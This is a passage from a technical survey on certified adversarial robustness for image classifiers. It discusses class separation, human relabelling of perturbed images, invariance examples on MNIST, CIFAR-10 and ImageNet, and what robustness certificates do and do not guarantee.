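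Traffic signs of different classes can be much closer together. The closest two are 0.90 apart, so if one has a certified radius of 0.5, the other's can be at most 0.40. If the first sign's radius were above 0.90, its certified region would contain the other, and the classifier would have to misclassify that second sign. An ordinary set-up could produce such a radius, since smoothing at σ = 0.25 can return radii of up to 0.95.

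A distance of 0.90 is equivalent to changing every value in these 32 by 32 pictures by four grey levels. Two well-lit signs with different symbols would normally differ by far more, so the closest pair is probably very dark or has very little contrast. If a panel could not read the signs, the pair would not give an upper bound on ε*, because the recorded labels would not be true labels in the sense used here.

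Separation between classes also makes robustness possible. Yang and colleagues prove that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier labels all of them correctly with a robust radius of at least r. This classifier assigns each image to the class with the closest member. A perturbation smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the predicted class stays the same.

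Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, test classifiers at a noise level of half the smallest distance between images of different classes, because a classifier can in principle avoid any loss of accuracy up to that level. Half the distance is 27 grey levels in the ℓ∞ norm for the CIFAR-10 training and test images together. The usual certified ℓ∞ radii for CIFAR-10 go up to 16 grey levels, so the certified regions around images of different classes in the dataset do not overlap.

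### Why the gap between samples is too large

Half the class separation is a safe radius for the images in the dataset, but people might still give a different label to some other picture within that radius. Two photographs differ in background, lighting and pose, which add to the distance between them but have little to do with the class. The picture of a cat nearest to a photograph of a dog on a lawn would keep the lawn and the light and change only the animal, but it is not in the dataset because nobody took that photograph.

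The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof would probably misclassify this picture, because it compares pixels and the altered picture is likely to be closer to the original dog than to any recorded cat. The proof shows that a robust classifier can match the recorded labels, but not that it can match the labels people would give to the pictures in between.

The smallest ℓ∞ distance between MNIST images of different classes is about 0.9, so going from one recorded digit to another of a different class almost always requires flipping at least one pixel between nearly black and nearly white. Risse and colleagues conclude that any change to a digit's class almost always requires such a flip. But when Tramèr and colleagues changed each pixel's value by at most 0.3, people saw a different digit in some of the altered images.

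### Edited photographs

Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple and left the rest of the picture alone. The edited picture is at an ℓ2 distance of 19 from the original. In a second photograph, they replaced a hermit crab with a strawberry, at a distance of 22. They also added random noise with the same norms to the originals and describe the change as imperceptible.

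An ℓ2 certificate with a radius above 19 for the goldfinch photograph would also cover the pineapple, so the classifier would have to give both images the same label. With a smaller radius, the classifier may still change its answer after a perturbation that leaves the bird clearly recognisable.

The norm of such an edit depends on the size of the object. If the object fills a square w pixels wide, and the edit changes the colour values there by a root-mean-square amount c, the ℓ2 norm is

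c · w · √3.

Changing an object 50 pixels wide by an average of 56 grey levels gives a norm of 19. The same average change to an object 8 pixels wide gives 3.0, the largest radius in the 2019 ImageNet results. People may be unable to identify an object that small, but changing one 20 pixels wide by about 22 grey levels also gives 3.0. A radius of 3.0 could therefore be too large for photographs whose subject is small or faint, even if it is far too small to cover replacing a goldfinch. Tramèr and colleagues also expect this problem in any dataset that contains small objects.

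For the ℓ∞ norm, Tramèr and colleagues cite examples from earlier work. In one, a perturbation of at most 16 grey levels made a picture of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. Both are ImageNet classes, but a panel might still answer "cat", so the true label has not clearly changed. Another study used perturbations of 32 grey levels to turn CIFAR-10 pictures gradually from one class into another. This is well below the 54 levels between the closest training images, so the gap between samples overstates ε* for some pictures. They also point to two defences designed for robustness at 32 levels on CIFAR-10, and suggest that these may already be insensitive to changes that matter to people.

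A better distance than the ℓ2 norm would solve the problem only if it put every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself. With that distance and one labelled example of each class, a program could classify every new picture as people do by choosing the class of the closest example.

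### Perturbations that change what people report

Editing by hand is slow, and the editor may miss a smaller change that would have the same effect. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used neural networks to search for such changes and then tested them on people.

The experiments used 224 by 224 pixel photographs from the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet. For each photograph, an algorithm repeatedly adjusted the pixels to change a network's answer while keeping the ℓ2 norm of the total perturbation within a fixed limit. In some trials the aim was any wrong class, and in others it was a particular one, such as bird for a photograph of a dog. The limits ranged from 0.1 to 50, with most of the analysis at 30 or below. One of the four networks had ordinary training, and the other three were trained on adversarial examples whose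 perturbations had ℓ2 norms of up to 1, 3 or 10.

Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and then the viewer chose one of the nine classes with no time limit. The researchers also included unaltered photographs and simple shapes, and used the shapes to correct for careless answers.

Perturbations from the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. Perturbations of norm 30 from the network trained at a norm of 3 led people to choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. But the screen had no "cannot tell" button, and someone guessing at random among nine classes would also miss the original 89% of the time, so this figure alone doesn't show that people saw a different animal.

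The targeted trials provide stronger evidence. At a norm of 30, people chose the intended class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. They could hardly have done so unless many of the pictures had come to resemble the target. Success varied with the starting picture:

| Starting picture | Intended class chosen |
|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet photographs | 60% |
| Photographs of the same nine classes from elsewhere | 51% |
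| Arbitrary photographs from the internet | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

Gaziv and colleagues also moved each picture directly towards a real photograph of the target class. Within a norm of 30, this had no effect on people's answers. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a perturbation of 30 covers less than a quarter of the distance. Perturbations found using the network changed the class over much shorter distances, which is further evidence that distances between photographs overstate ε*.

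For many photographs, then, ε* is at most 30. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that the targeted success rate passed 10% at a norm of about 9 for the most effective network. Few viewers had switched to the target class at that norm, so 9 is not a typical upper bound for ε*. The short viewing time does not seem to explain the results, because the disruption was about the same for viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds. Looking for longer might still help people recover the original class.

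Certified radii on ImageNet are far below these norms, and those of the 2019 smoothing classifiers could not exceed 3.81. Current ImageNet certificates are therefore unlikely to extend as far as any perturbation known to change the true label, unless the subject is small or faint. However, the networks are imperfect models of human vision, and Gaziv and colleagues do not claim that they find every small perturbation that changes what people see. People needed a perturbation about twice as large as a similar network did for the same amount of disruption, so a closer model of human vision might find smaller perturbations that work on people.

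### Relabelling attacked CIFAR-10 images

CIFAR-10 pictures are small enough for the usual radii to matter. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy on the test set when AutoAttack could change every pixel value by up to 8 grey levels. Three team members and GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 pictures that the network got wrong under attack, and the three people later labelled the originals.

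A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, or about 280, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class. The rest showed no clear object, so they do not count as label changes under the definition of ε*.

An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8 grey levels has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.74 on CIFAR-10. The label-changing distance may therefore be at most 1.74 for up to 2.8% of the test set. If a classifier certifies the original class of one of these images at 1.75, 2.0 or 2.25, all common radii for smoothing, it must be wrong about the attacked version. A radius of 1.75 would have seemed safe judging by half the distance between the closest CIFAR-10 images, which is about 1.8.

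The 2.8% is a rough estimate. It relies on only three labellers from the research team, and they also mislabelled some of the original pictures, so some may have been unclear before the attack. But the attack was designed to fool a network. One designed to fool people might change the label of more pictures within the same limit, including some of the 7,371 that nobody relabelled because the network had classified them correctly.

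On average, people gave the original class for about 64% of the attacked pictures. If they had also been right about every picture the network classified correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from networks of different sizes to predict that accuracy under this attack would level off near 90%, however much computing power went into training. They conclude that perfect robustness on this benchmark is impossible.

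This result is compatible with one from Yang and colleagues that seems to show the opposite. They proved that a perfectly robust classifier exists for well-separated data. They also trained a network with access to the CIFAR-10 test images, and it kept 99.99% accuracy under an attack of about the same size. However, the benchmark scores attacked pictures by their original labels. If a picture near a photograph of a horse looks like a different animal to people, a classifier that still labels it "horse" is marked correct, and one that agrees with people is marked wrong.

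### A limit that applies to every classifier

In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) prove that small perturbations can change the class of most images, whatever the classifier. Their theorem covers all possible pictures of n by n pixels with h colour channels and b bits per value, including pictures that look like television static. They call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one picture but no more than half of all possible pictures, a limit that at most one class can exceed.

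For the ℓ2 norm and any c > 0, the theorem states that in an interesting class, less than a share 2e^(−c²/2) of the pictures keep their class under every perturbation of size

c + 2n√h / 2ᵇ.

A c of 1.67 makes the share one half, and a c of 3.26 makes it 1%. With the usual 8 bits per value, the following ℓ2 distances are enough to change the class:

| Picture size | For at least half of the class | For at least 99% of the class |
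|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 pixels | 4.7 | 6.3 |

A second version of the theorem is about the number of values that have to change. For ImageNet-sized images, changing about 630 of the 150,528 values is enough for 99% of the class.

A classifier that compares a picture's total brightness with the midpoint of its range shows why the ℓ2 distance is so small. If a picture's d values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, their total has a standard deviation of √(d/12). Raising every value by t raises the total by td and has an ℓ2 norm of t√d. A perturbation with a norm of 1/√12, or about 0.29, therefore moves the total by one standard deviation, however many pixels the picture has. Most random pictures are within two or three standard deviations of the threshold, so a perturbation with a norm below 1 is enough to change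 their class.

Other ways of dividing up the images cannot do much better, because in a high-dimensional space, a set that fills at most half of the space has nearly all of its volume close to its boundary. The second term in the formula allows for rounding to whole grey levels and shrinks as the number of bits increases.

Dai and Gifford also apply the theorem to people. They imagine a person in a room who labels pictures on a monitor or leaves them unlabeled, while a computer stores the answers so that the same picture always gets the same answer. The person and computer together form a classifier. If at least half of all possible pictures look like static and get no label, the labeled pictures form an interesting class, so a small perturbation can remove the label from most of them.

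The theorem does not give an upper bound on ε* for a photograph. A perturbed picture may end up with no label, but the definition of ε* requires a new label. More importantly, the theorem weights all possible pixel arrays equally, and photographs are such a tiny fraction of these arrays that every photograph could be in the exceptional 1%. For the same reason, the figure of 6.3 does not limit the certified radii a classifier can achieve on ImageNet photographs.

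Doubling a photograph's width and height doubles the ℓ2 norm of a given edit, such as replacing the goldfinch with a pineapple, but doesn't change c in the theorem. The largest useful ℓ2 radius for a photograph should therefore grow with resolution, while the theorem's limit for typical arrays stays nearly constant if the number of bits is high.

Dai and Gifford argue that classifiers should be somewhat sensitive to small perturbations. They draw a thin outline of a parachute over a photograph and over random static, and a viewer recognises the parachute in both, although few pixels have changed. A classifier that agrees with people has to respond to the outline too, so its robust radius should be no larger than the distance at which people would change their answer.

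## Certificates that extend past a change of true label

An invariance example is a perturbed image whose true label has changed while the classifier's prediction has stayed the same. It is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example:

| | Classifier's prediction | True label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial example | Changes | Stays the same |
| Invariance example | Stays the same | Changes |

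Changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten three into a five. A classifier that still labels the image a three is not sensitive enough to the change, whereas ordinary adversarial examples work because a classifier is too sensitive.

The term comes from Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built a network that can run backwards, from output to image. Its output contains the class scores and a remainder that doesn't affect the classification. They combined the class scores of one image with the remainder of another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. This worked for almost any image from MNIST or ImageNet, and a search-based version also worked on an ordinary ImageNet network.

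Invariance examples can lie at any distance from the original image, so we can learn little from them about a certificate with a limited radius. Tramèr and colleagues therefore count only those within a fixed distance. Without this limit, any five that the classifier mistakes for a three would trivially be an invariance example of every correctly classified three. They also count an altered image only if people assign it a new class, which excludes images that nobody can label.

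### When a certificate guarantees an error

We can picture all images as points on a sheet of paper, where a curve separates the images that people call "three", on the left, from those they call "five", on the right. The distance from an image x on the left to the curve is the label-changing distance ε*(x). The certified region is a circle of radius R around x.

If R is smaller than ε*(x), the circle contains only threes, so a classifier that labels x correctly also labels every other image in the circle correctly. It may still misclassify threes outside the circle that look almost the same as x.

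If R is larger than ε*(x), the circle crosses the curve and contains a five. The certificate guarantees that the classifier gives this five the same label as x, so the classifier must be wrong about at least one of the two images. If it labels x correctly, the five is an invariance example.

Finding such an error does not require access to the classifier. An ordinary attack exploits a weakness in a particular network, but a single picture of a five inside the certified region of a three proves an error in any classifier with that certificate.

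### The MNIST experiment

Tramèr and colleagues looked for such pictures on MNIST, which they considered the only image dataset on which networks could then resist large perturbations. For each ℓ∞ limit, 0.3 and 0.4, a program altered 100 random test digits:

1. It took training digits of other classes and rotated them by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to 6 pixels, slanted them by up to 20% and resized them by up to 50%. These changes should not affect a digit's label.
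2. It chose the transformed digit closest to the test digit. It considered only target classes that had given convincing results, such as fours and sevens for a one.
3. It moved each pixel of the test digit towards the chosen digit, by no more than the limit.

A second program limited the number of changed pixels instead. It grouped the differences between the two digits into clusters, tried different combinations of clusters, and used an image-generating network to pick the result that looked most like the new class. This halved the number of changed pixels, to an average of 26 in the successful examples. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an editor that enforced the limit on each pixel.

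Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. This gave about 2,000 judgements of altered digits, or roughly five per image. The stated rule was that a label had changed if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new one. The reported success rates are:

| Digits | Label changed |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| ℓ∞ norm of 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ norm of 0.3, hand-made | 26% |
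| ℓ∞ norm of 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ norm of 0.4, hand-made | 88% |
| About 26 changed pixels, automated | 55% |

All the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% of them agreed on each of the other two.

The automated rates of 55% and 21% appear to be based on a looser rule than 70% agreement. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) described an earlier version of the study in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Their table has the same rates, but they write that only 48 and 14 of the 100 images reached the 70% threshold. For the changed-pixel attack, both versions also list 34 images that kept their label and 18 without a consensus. Adding these to the 48 gives 100 images, but adding them to the 55 gives 107. The higher figures are probably based on the most common answer for each image, which is also how Tramèr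 and colleagues chose the images for testing classifiers. They state that the 88% for hand-made digits meets the 70% rule.

At a limit of 0.4, the person changed the label far more often than the program did, so the program's rate greatly understates how many digits have an image of another class within that distance.

### A certified network that disagrees with people

Tramèr and colleagues tested their images on a network that Zhang and colleagues had trained for certification by bound propagation. The network's certified accuracy, measured against the original MNIST labels, was 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4.

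On the 100 automated images at that limit, the network gave the original label to 96% but agreed with people's labels on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made images, it agreed with people's labels on 12%, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

A network that never changed its answer would score the same. It would agree with people on exactly the images whose true label the edit did not change, which make up 63% of the automated set and 12% of the hand-made one. Because the network doesn't respond to the edits, the two scores depend only on how often the edits changed the true label.

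The certificates are mathematically correct, but most of them guarantee that the classifier mislabels some image within the certified radius. If 87% of test digits have a certificate at 0.4 and 88% have an image of another class within 0.4, at least 75% must have both. The 88% is estimated from only 50 digits, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 94%. Even at the lower end, at least 63% of test digits would have a certified region that contains a misclassified image.

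Jacobsen and colleagues show how a network can be this insensitive. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a classifier can first round every pixel to 0 or 1. Almost any change smaller than 0.5 then has no effect on its output. People can still see a grey stroke with a brightness of 0.4 on a black background, but rounding removes it. In their examples, a one and an altered version that people read as a four become identical after rounding.

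### Whether robust training makes the fault worse

The next table shows each model's accuracy under ordinary ℓ∞ attacks, scored by the original labels, and how often it agrees with people on invariance examples. ABS classifies a digit by fitting a learned model of each class to it. Binary-ABS does the same after rounding every pixel to black or white.

| Network | Accuracy under attack, 0.3 | Agreement with people, 0.3 | Accuracy under attack, 0.4 | Agreement with people, 0.4 |
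|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Trained on attacks of 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

The agreement figures cover only the automated images whose label had changed, 21 at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4, so the undefended network's 33% is just seven images.

The comparison also depends on which undefended network is used. On the changed-pixel examples, the 2020 paper reports 80% agreement for an undefended network, while the 2019 version reports 54% for its baseline. Both versions report the same scores for the five defended networks, two of which, at 56% and 58%, score slightly above the 2019 baseline.

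A comparison of networks with the same design is more convincing. Tramèr and colleagues trained such networks on ℓ∞ attacks of increasing size, up to 0.4, and found that those trained on larger attacks agreed less with people on invariance examples. Even training on attacks smaller than 0.1 had some effect. A network trained on attacks of size 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under attack at 0.3, yet it made more invariance errors at that distance than an undefended network. Training can therefore make a network insensitive at distances where it provides hardly any robustness.

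Rauter, Nocker and colleagues found the same pattern with their own MNIST network in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). Training on attacks of size 0.3 raised the network's accuracy under attack from zero to 88.9%, but reduced its accuracy on invariance examples from 80.0% to 57.9%. This replication is only partly independent because they used the hand-made test images from the 2020 study.

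Rauter and colleagues then tried to correct the fault by adding invariance examples to the training data. The program that generates these images cannot determine whether an edit has changed the label, and training an undefended network on its labels cut accuracy on ordinary digits from 99.9% to 7.9%. They therefore asked ten people to label 500 images. A network trained on both these images and ordinary attacks reached 79.0% accuracy under attack and 71.0% on invariance examples. Its accuracy was 10 points lower under attack and 13 points higher on invariance examples than that of a network trained on attacks alone.

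*Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (2022) reports a similar imbalance. An adversarially trained network scored 98.95% under a simple attack but 85.67% on invariance examples. Adding a training term that groups images by class improved the second score with little effect on the first.

### Why one radius cannot prevent both errors

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the distance itself. They call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Their argument has four steps:

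1. The ℓp norms are not aligned with human labels. Harmless noise can move a photograph as far as an edit that replaces its subject.
2. Where alignment fails for an image x, some image x₁ with the same true label is farther from x than the nearest image x₂ with a different one. The distance to x₂ is ε*(x).
3. If the classifier is robust only up to ε*(x) or less, the guarantee does not reach x₁, and the classifier may misclassify it.
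4. If the classifier is robust beyond ε*(x), it gives x₂ the same label as x, which is an error.

Robustness within a fixed distance therefore cannot rule out both kinds of error. But the third step shows only that the classifier may be wrong about x₁, and a classifier that always agreed with people would label both x₁ and x₂ correctly. The argument limits what a guarantee for a ball can establish, without limiting how good a classifier can be.

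Choosing a separate radius for each image would avoid the fourth step, but it would require knowing the distance ε*(x), which varies between images. Jacobsen and colleagues found in the 2019 study that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, and concluded that setting one radius for a whole dataset may be hard.

Replacing the ℓp norm with an aligned distance would solve the problem, but constructing one is as hard as classifying every image as people do, because an aligned distance would make it possible to classify any image from one labelled example of each class. Tramèr and colleagues also prove the converse, that a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images with the same label and 1 otherwise.

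However, such a distance would be useless for certification. Any radius below 1 would cover exactly the images that the perfect classifier puts in the same class, so computing the region would require already knowing the correct classification, which the certificate is meant to support.

A certificate needs only a region around one image in which the label stays the same, whereas full alignment requires a photograph of a black dog at night to be closer to every other picture of a dog than to any picture of a cat. The proof rules out an easy way to find a fully aligned distance, but a distance better than the ℓ2 norm may still be feasible.

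### Features that are too robust

A network can have high certified accuracy at an excessive radius because some features of a dataset predict the label and are hard to change, but are not what people use to decide the class. Tramèr and colleagues call them overly robust features and show their effect in a small mathematical model. Each example belongs to a class z, which is +1 or −1, and has these features:

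- x₁ equals z/2. People decide the label from its sign, so a change of just over 0.5 can reverse the true label.
- x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- Each of d further features has an average of z/√d and a variance of k.

In the real world, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. People who compile datasets remove unusual cases, which the model represents by setting k to 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.02, x₂ matches the class 99% of the time.

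A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ gives the same output under any ℓ∞ perturbation below 1, so its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.99 is about 99%, ignoring a small share of mislabelled examples in the model. But changing x₁ by 0.51 reverses the true label of any example without affecting this classifier's output. An attacker can therefore make the classifier wrong every time, within its certified radius.

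The benchmark score cannot reveal this fault, because the test examples come from the same tidy source as the training examples, and x₁ and x₂ almost always agree in both sets. Certified accuracy is also calculated from only the unaltered example's label, on the assumption that this label holds throughout the region.

The most accurate classifier for the same tidy data is too sensitive, rather than not sensitive enough. It relies partly on the d weak features, so shifting each of them towards the wrong class by an amount on the order of 1/√d is enough to change its answer.

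Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels is an overly robust feature of MNIST. It predicts the digit 8 fairly well in that dataset and withstands ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.4, but writing with a thick pen would also increase it.

In their 2018 study, Jacobsen and colleagues added one pixel to the edge of each MNIST training image, in a position that revealed the class. An ordinary network made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of test images without the pixel. If the test images had contained it too, a classifier that used only this pixel could have had nearly perfect certified accuracy at a radius of 0.4.

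A classifier can also have nearly perfect accuracy while ignoring some of its input. In the 2019 study, a classifier had to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. It ignored ten of the coordinates but was still right almost every time, because those ten typically account for only 2% of a point's squared length. Changing just those coordinates by a total ℓ2 distance of about 0.7 moves a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's output. Ordinary attacks that keep a point on its sphere find errors only on the outer sphere, so they would not have revealed this problem for points on the inner one.

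If designers know that a feature should not matter, they can vary it at random during training. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits slightly before adding the ℓ∞ attack. This made it harder to train networks that resist large perturbations, which is expected if some of those perturbations change the true label. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on invariance examples, but those trained on large attacks still agreed less often than an undefended network.

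### How far the result reaches

The MNIST result depends on unusually large radii. A limit of 0.4 is 102 grey levels, compared with the usual 8 on CIFAR-10. MNIST digits are also centred, upright and almost black and white, so a network can ignore large changes without losing test accuracy.

The evidence is less direct for ℓ2 certificates on MNIST. A change to 26 pixels can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 5.1, more than twice the largest usual radius of 2.25. Edits of 0.4 per pixel would stay within 2.25 if they changed at most 31 pixels, but Tramèr and colleagues do not report how many pixels the hand-made edits changed.

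On ImageNet, certified ℓ2 radii are still far smaller than the ℓ2 norms of the published edits that replace an object. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same conflict to appear on ImageNet once networks become robust to larger perturbations.

CIFAR-10 lies between the two. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain et al., 2022) treats ℓ∞ perturbations of 8 grey levels as too small to change an image's class. It reports that at 16 levels some attacked images keep their class and others partly take on a new one, and that at 32 the class often changes. In one example, a frog looks partly like a deer at 16 levels, but standard adversarial training would still label it "frog". Such conflicting labels may explain why training at 16 levels instead of 8 reduced one method's accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9%.

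One remedy is to train the network differently on perturbations that should preserve the true label and those that may change it. For the first kind, training searches for attacks with a small perceptual distance from the original image. For the second, it lets the network's answer move partly towards its own prediction for a more strongly attacked image. This improved accuracy under attack at both 8 and 16 levels, but no person checks the labels during training, so the method works only as far as the network's predictions resemble human ones.

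Later evidence suggests that even a change of 8 levels does not always preserve the true label. Bartoldson and colleagues judged the attacked versions of some CIFAR-10 images invalid. When they removed those images from the benchmark, their network's accuracy under attack rose from 73.71% to 79.49%.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes two images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Within a limit of 8 levels, an attack changed a classifier's answer from "house" to "road" for one image and from "sea" to "mountain" for the other. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly gave the new answers too. Two selected images and one audience's answers are weak evidence of how often an attack within this limit also changes what people see.

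The attacked network's prediction changed along with people's labels for these CIFAR images, so none of them is an invariance example for that network. But a classifier that certified the original class at a radius of 8 levels would misclassify them.

A limit on certified accuracy could help identify radii that are too large. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) derives one from the Bayes error, the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have because the classes overlap. The limit falls as the radius grows, and more steeply for CIFAR-10 than for Fashion-MNIST. But if the overlap is estimated only from the images in a dataset, the limit can fail to reflect label changes in the untested images between them.

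### Invariance at larger distances

Robust networks are less invariant than ordinary ones in at least one respect. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network assigned the image to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 20 or fewer for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, the number fell as accuracy under attack rose.

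This is consistent with the MNIST result, because a network can accept a narrower range of images overall and still ignore a meaningful change close to a particular image. The confidence threshold may also account for some of the trend. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, so requiring 90% confidence excludes more images for them than for ordinary networks.

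Adversarial training does not seem to help with large perturbations of real photographs. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* describes an attack that pushes a CIFAR-10 image at least a chosen ℓ2 distance from the original while preserving the network's answer. It succeeded on every image tested, including against an adversarially trained network. In a pilot with five people, recognition fell from 85% for unaltered images to 37% at a distance of 8 and 8% at 16. At 16, participants chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time, so most of these images have no new class and are not invariance examples. The largest of the usual certified radii for CIFAR-10 is 2.25, well short of these distances, and participants still recognised 88% of the images at 2.5.

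## Valid certificates and high averages that say little

A certificate is uninformative about a property if the system would have issued it whether or not the property holds. Suppose a driver-assistance system certifies its answer "stop sign". If it would have certified a wrong answer just as readily, the certificate does not help its user learn whether the sign really is a stop sign, even when the proof is correct. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) examines a different fault, in which floating-point arithmetic makes the radius wrong and the certificate invalid.

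Most certificates are useful but inconclusive evidence that a prediction is correct. A certificate is evidence of this if correct predictions receive certificates more often than wrong ones do.

### Constant classifiers and confident mistakes

A constant classifier gives the same class for every image, so no perturbation can change its answer, and a certificate of any radius is valid for it. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, 90% of its answers would be wrong, even though their certificates are valid.

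Cullen and colleagues describe a partly random classifier that returns one fixed class with probability 0.75, whatever the image. Smoothing gives every image, including static, a radius of about 0.67σ. That radius looks like an ordinary result for a moderately difficult photograph, even though the classifier ignores the image.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that, for real-valued inputs, only a constant classifier can be robust at every possible image. If two images receive different classes, the prediction must change somewhere on the line between them, and an image at that point has a robust radius of zero. The paper concludes that nobody can certify the robustness of a non-trivial classifier. This is true of robustness at every possible input, but a photograph some distance from the decision boundary can still have a valid certificate.

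The certification algorithm of Cohen and colleagues can also certify a useful classifier's mistakes, because it never receives the true label. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, imagine a network that labels a cat "dog" because there is a tennis ball in the picture. If the ball remains recognisable under noise and the network labels 99% of the noisy copies "dog", the certified radius is the same as if it had labelled 99% of them "cat".

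Certificates for wrong predictions are common at small radii. In the ImageNet test of Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing certified 70.1% of images at radius 0.14, but only 56.1% of all images were both certified and correctly classified, so about one in five certified predictions was wrong.

The certificate was probably still some evidence of correctness. If the classifier labeled 60% of all images correctly, then 93% of its correct predictions and 35% of its wrong ones would have received a certificate. A certificate would therefore raise the chance that a prediction was correct from 60% to 80%.

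Two studies seem to disagree about whether a larger radius means a more trustworthy prediction. *RAT* (2025) found that misclassified images have smaller robust radii than correctly classified ones, and that an estimate of the robust radius detected mistakes better than other confidence measures on many benchmarks. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that the certified radii of the 2019 smoothing networks correlate very little with the networks' prediction scores. It also shows images with small radii that look much like images with large radii.

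These results are compatible because the 2020 paper compared radii with the network's own confidence, which can be high for a wrong answer, rather than with correctness. It also used certified radii, and the sampling ceiling gave many of its ImageNet images the same radius of about 0.95. A large radius may therefore be a reasonable hint that a prediction is correct, but the proof doesn't establish how strong.

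### Whether someone has already altered the image

Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image with a different prediction, although papers often describe it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the image is unaltered and the prediction is correct, that nearest image may be an adversarial example. But if an attacker has already altered the image so that the classifier mislabels it, the nearest image with a different prediction may be one that the classifier gets right. The certificate then means that changes smaller than the radius won't correct the mistake.

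*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) showed that altered images can receive both a wrong label and a large certified radius, and concluded that a certificate does not show whether anyone has attacked the image.

Altered images may tend to have smaller radii, because attacks often leave them close to a decision boundary. Cullen and colleagues accept this as a rule of thumb that could help rank images by risk, but note that no theory supports it. They argue that users can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate. Yet a missing certificate is weak evidence of an attack, since the classifier that Zargarbashi and colleagues tested failed to certify 30% of ordinary ImageNet images.

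Mangal and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They prove that if a system certifies the image it receives, that image is not an adversarial example, provided the attacker's perturbation is no larger than the certified radius. The proof relies on distance being the same in both directions. If an attacker moves an image by at most 0.5, the original lies within 0.5 of the received image. A certificate with a radius of 0.57 around the received image therefore covers the original, and the classifier must give both the same class.

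The two papers use different meanings of "attacked". Mangal and colleagues count an image as adversarial only if the alteration has changed the prediction. For a received image with certified radius R, the two arguments together give these answers:

| Question | Answer from the certificate |
|---|---|
| Has someone altered the image? | Unknown |
| Has an alteration smaller than R changed the prediction? | No |
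| Has a larger alteration changed the prediction? | Unknown |
| Is the prediction correct? | Unknown |

Many users mainly care whether an alteration changed the classifier's prediction, since one that didn't does no harm. A certificate rules out such a change only if the attacker stays within the certified radius. An attacker who knows that a system trusts certificates of radius 0.5 has a reason to make a larger alteration.

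The answer depends on the type of certificate, as patch attacks show. In these attacks, an attacker can change the pixels in one small square in any way. One common defence covers parts of the image with masks and certifies the image if the prediction stays the same under every pair of masks. In testing, researchers compare these predictions with the true label. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that a deployed system doesn't know the true label, so it has to use the classifier's own prediction instead.

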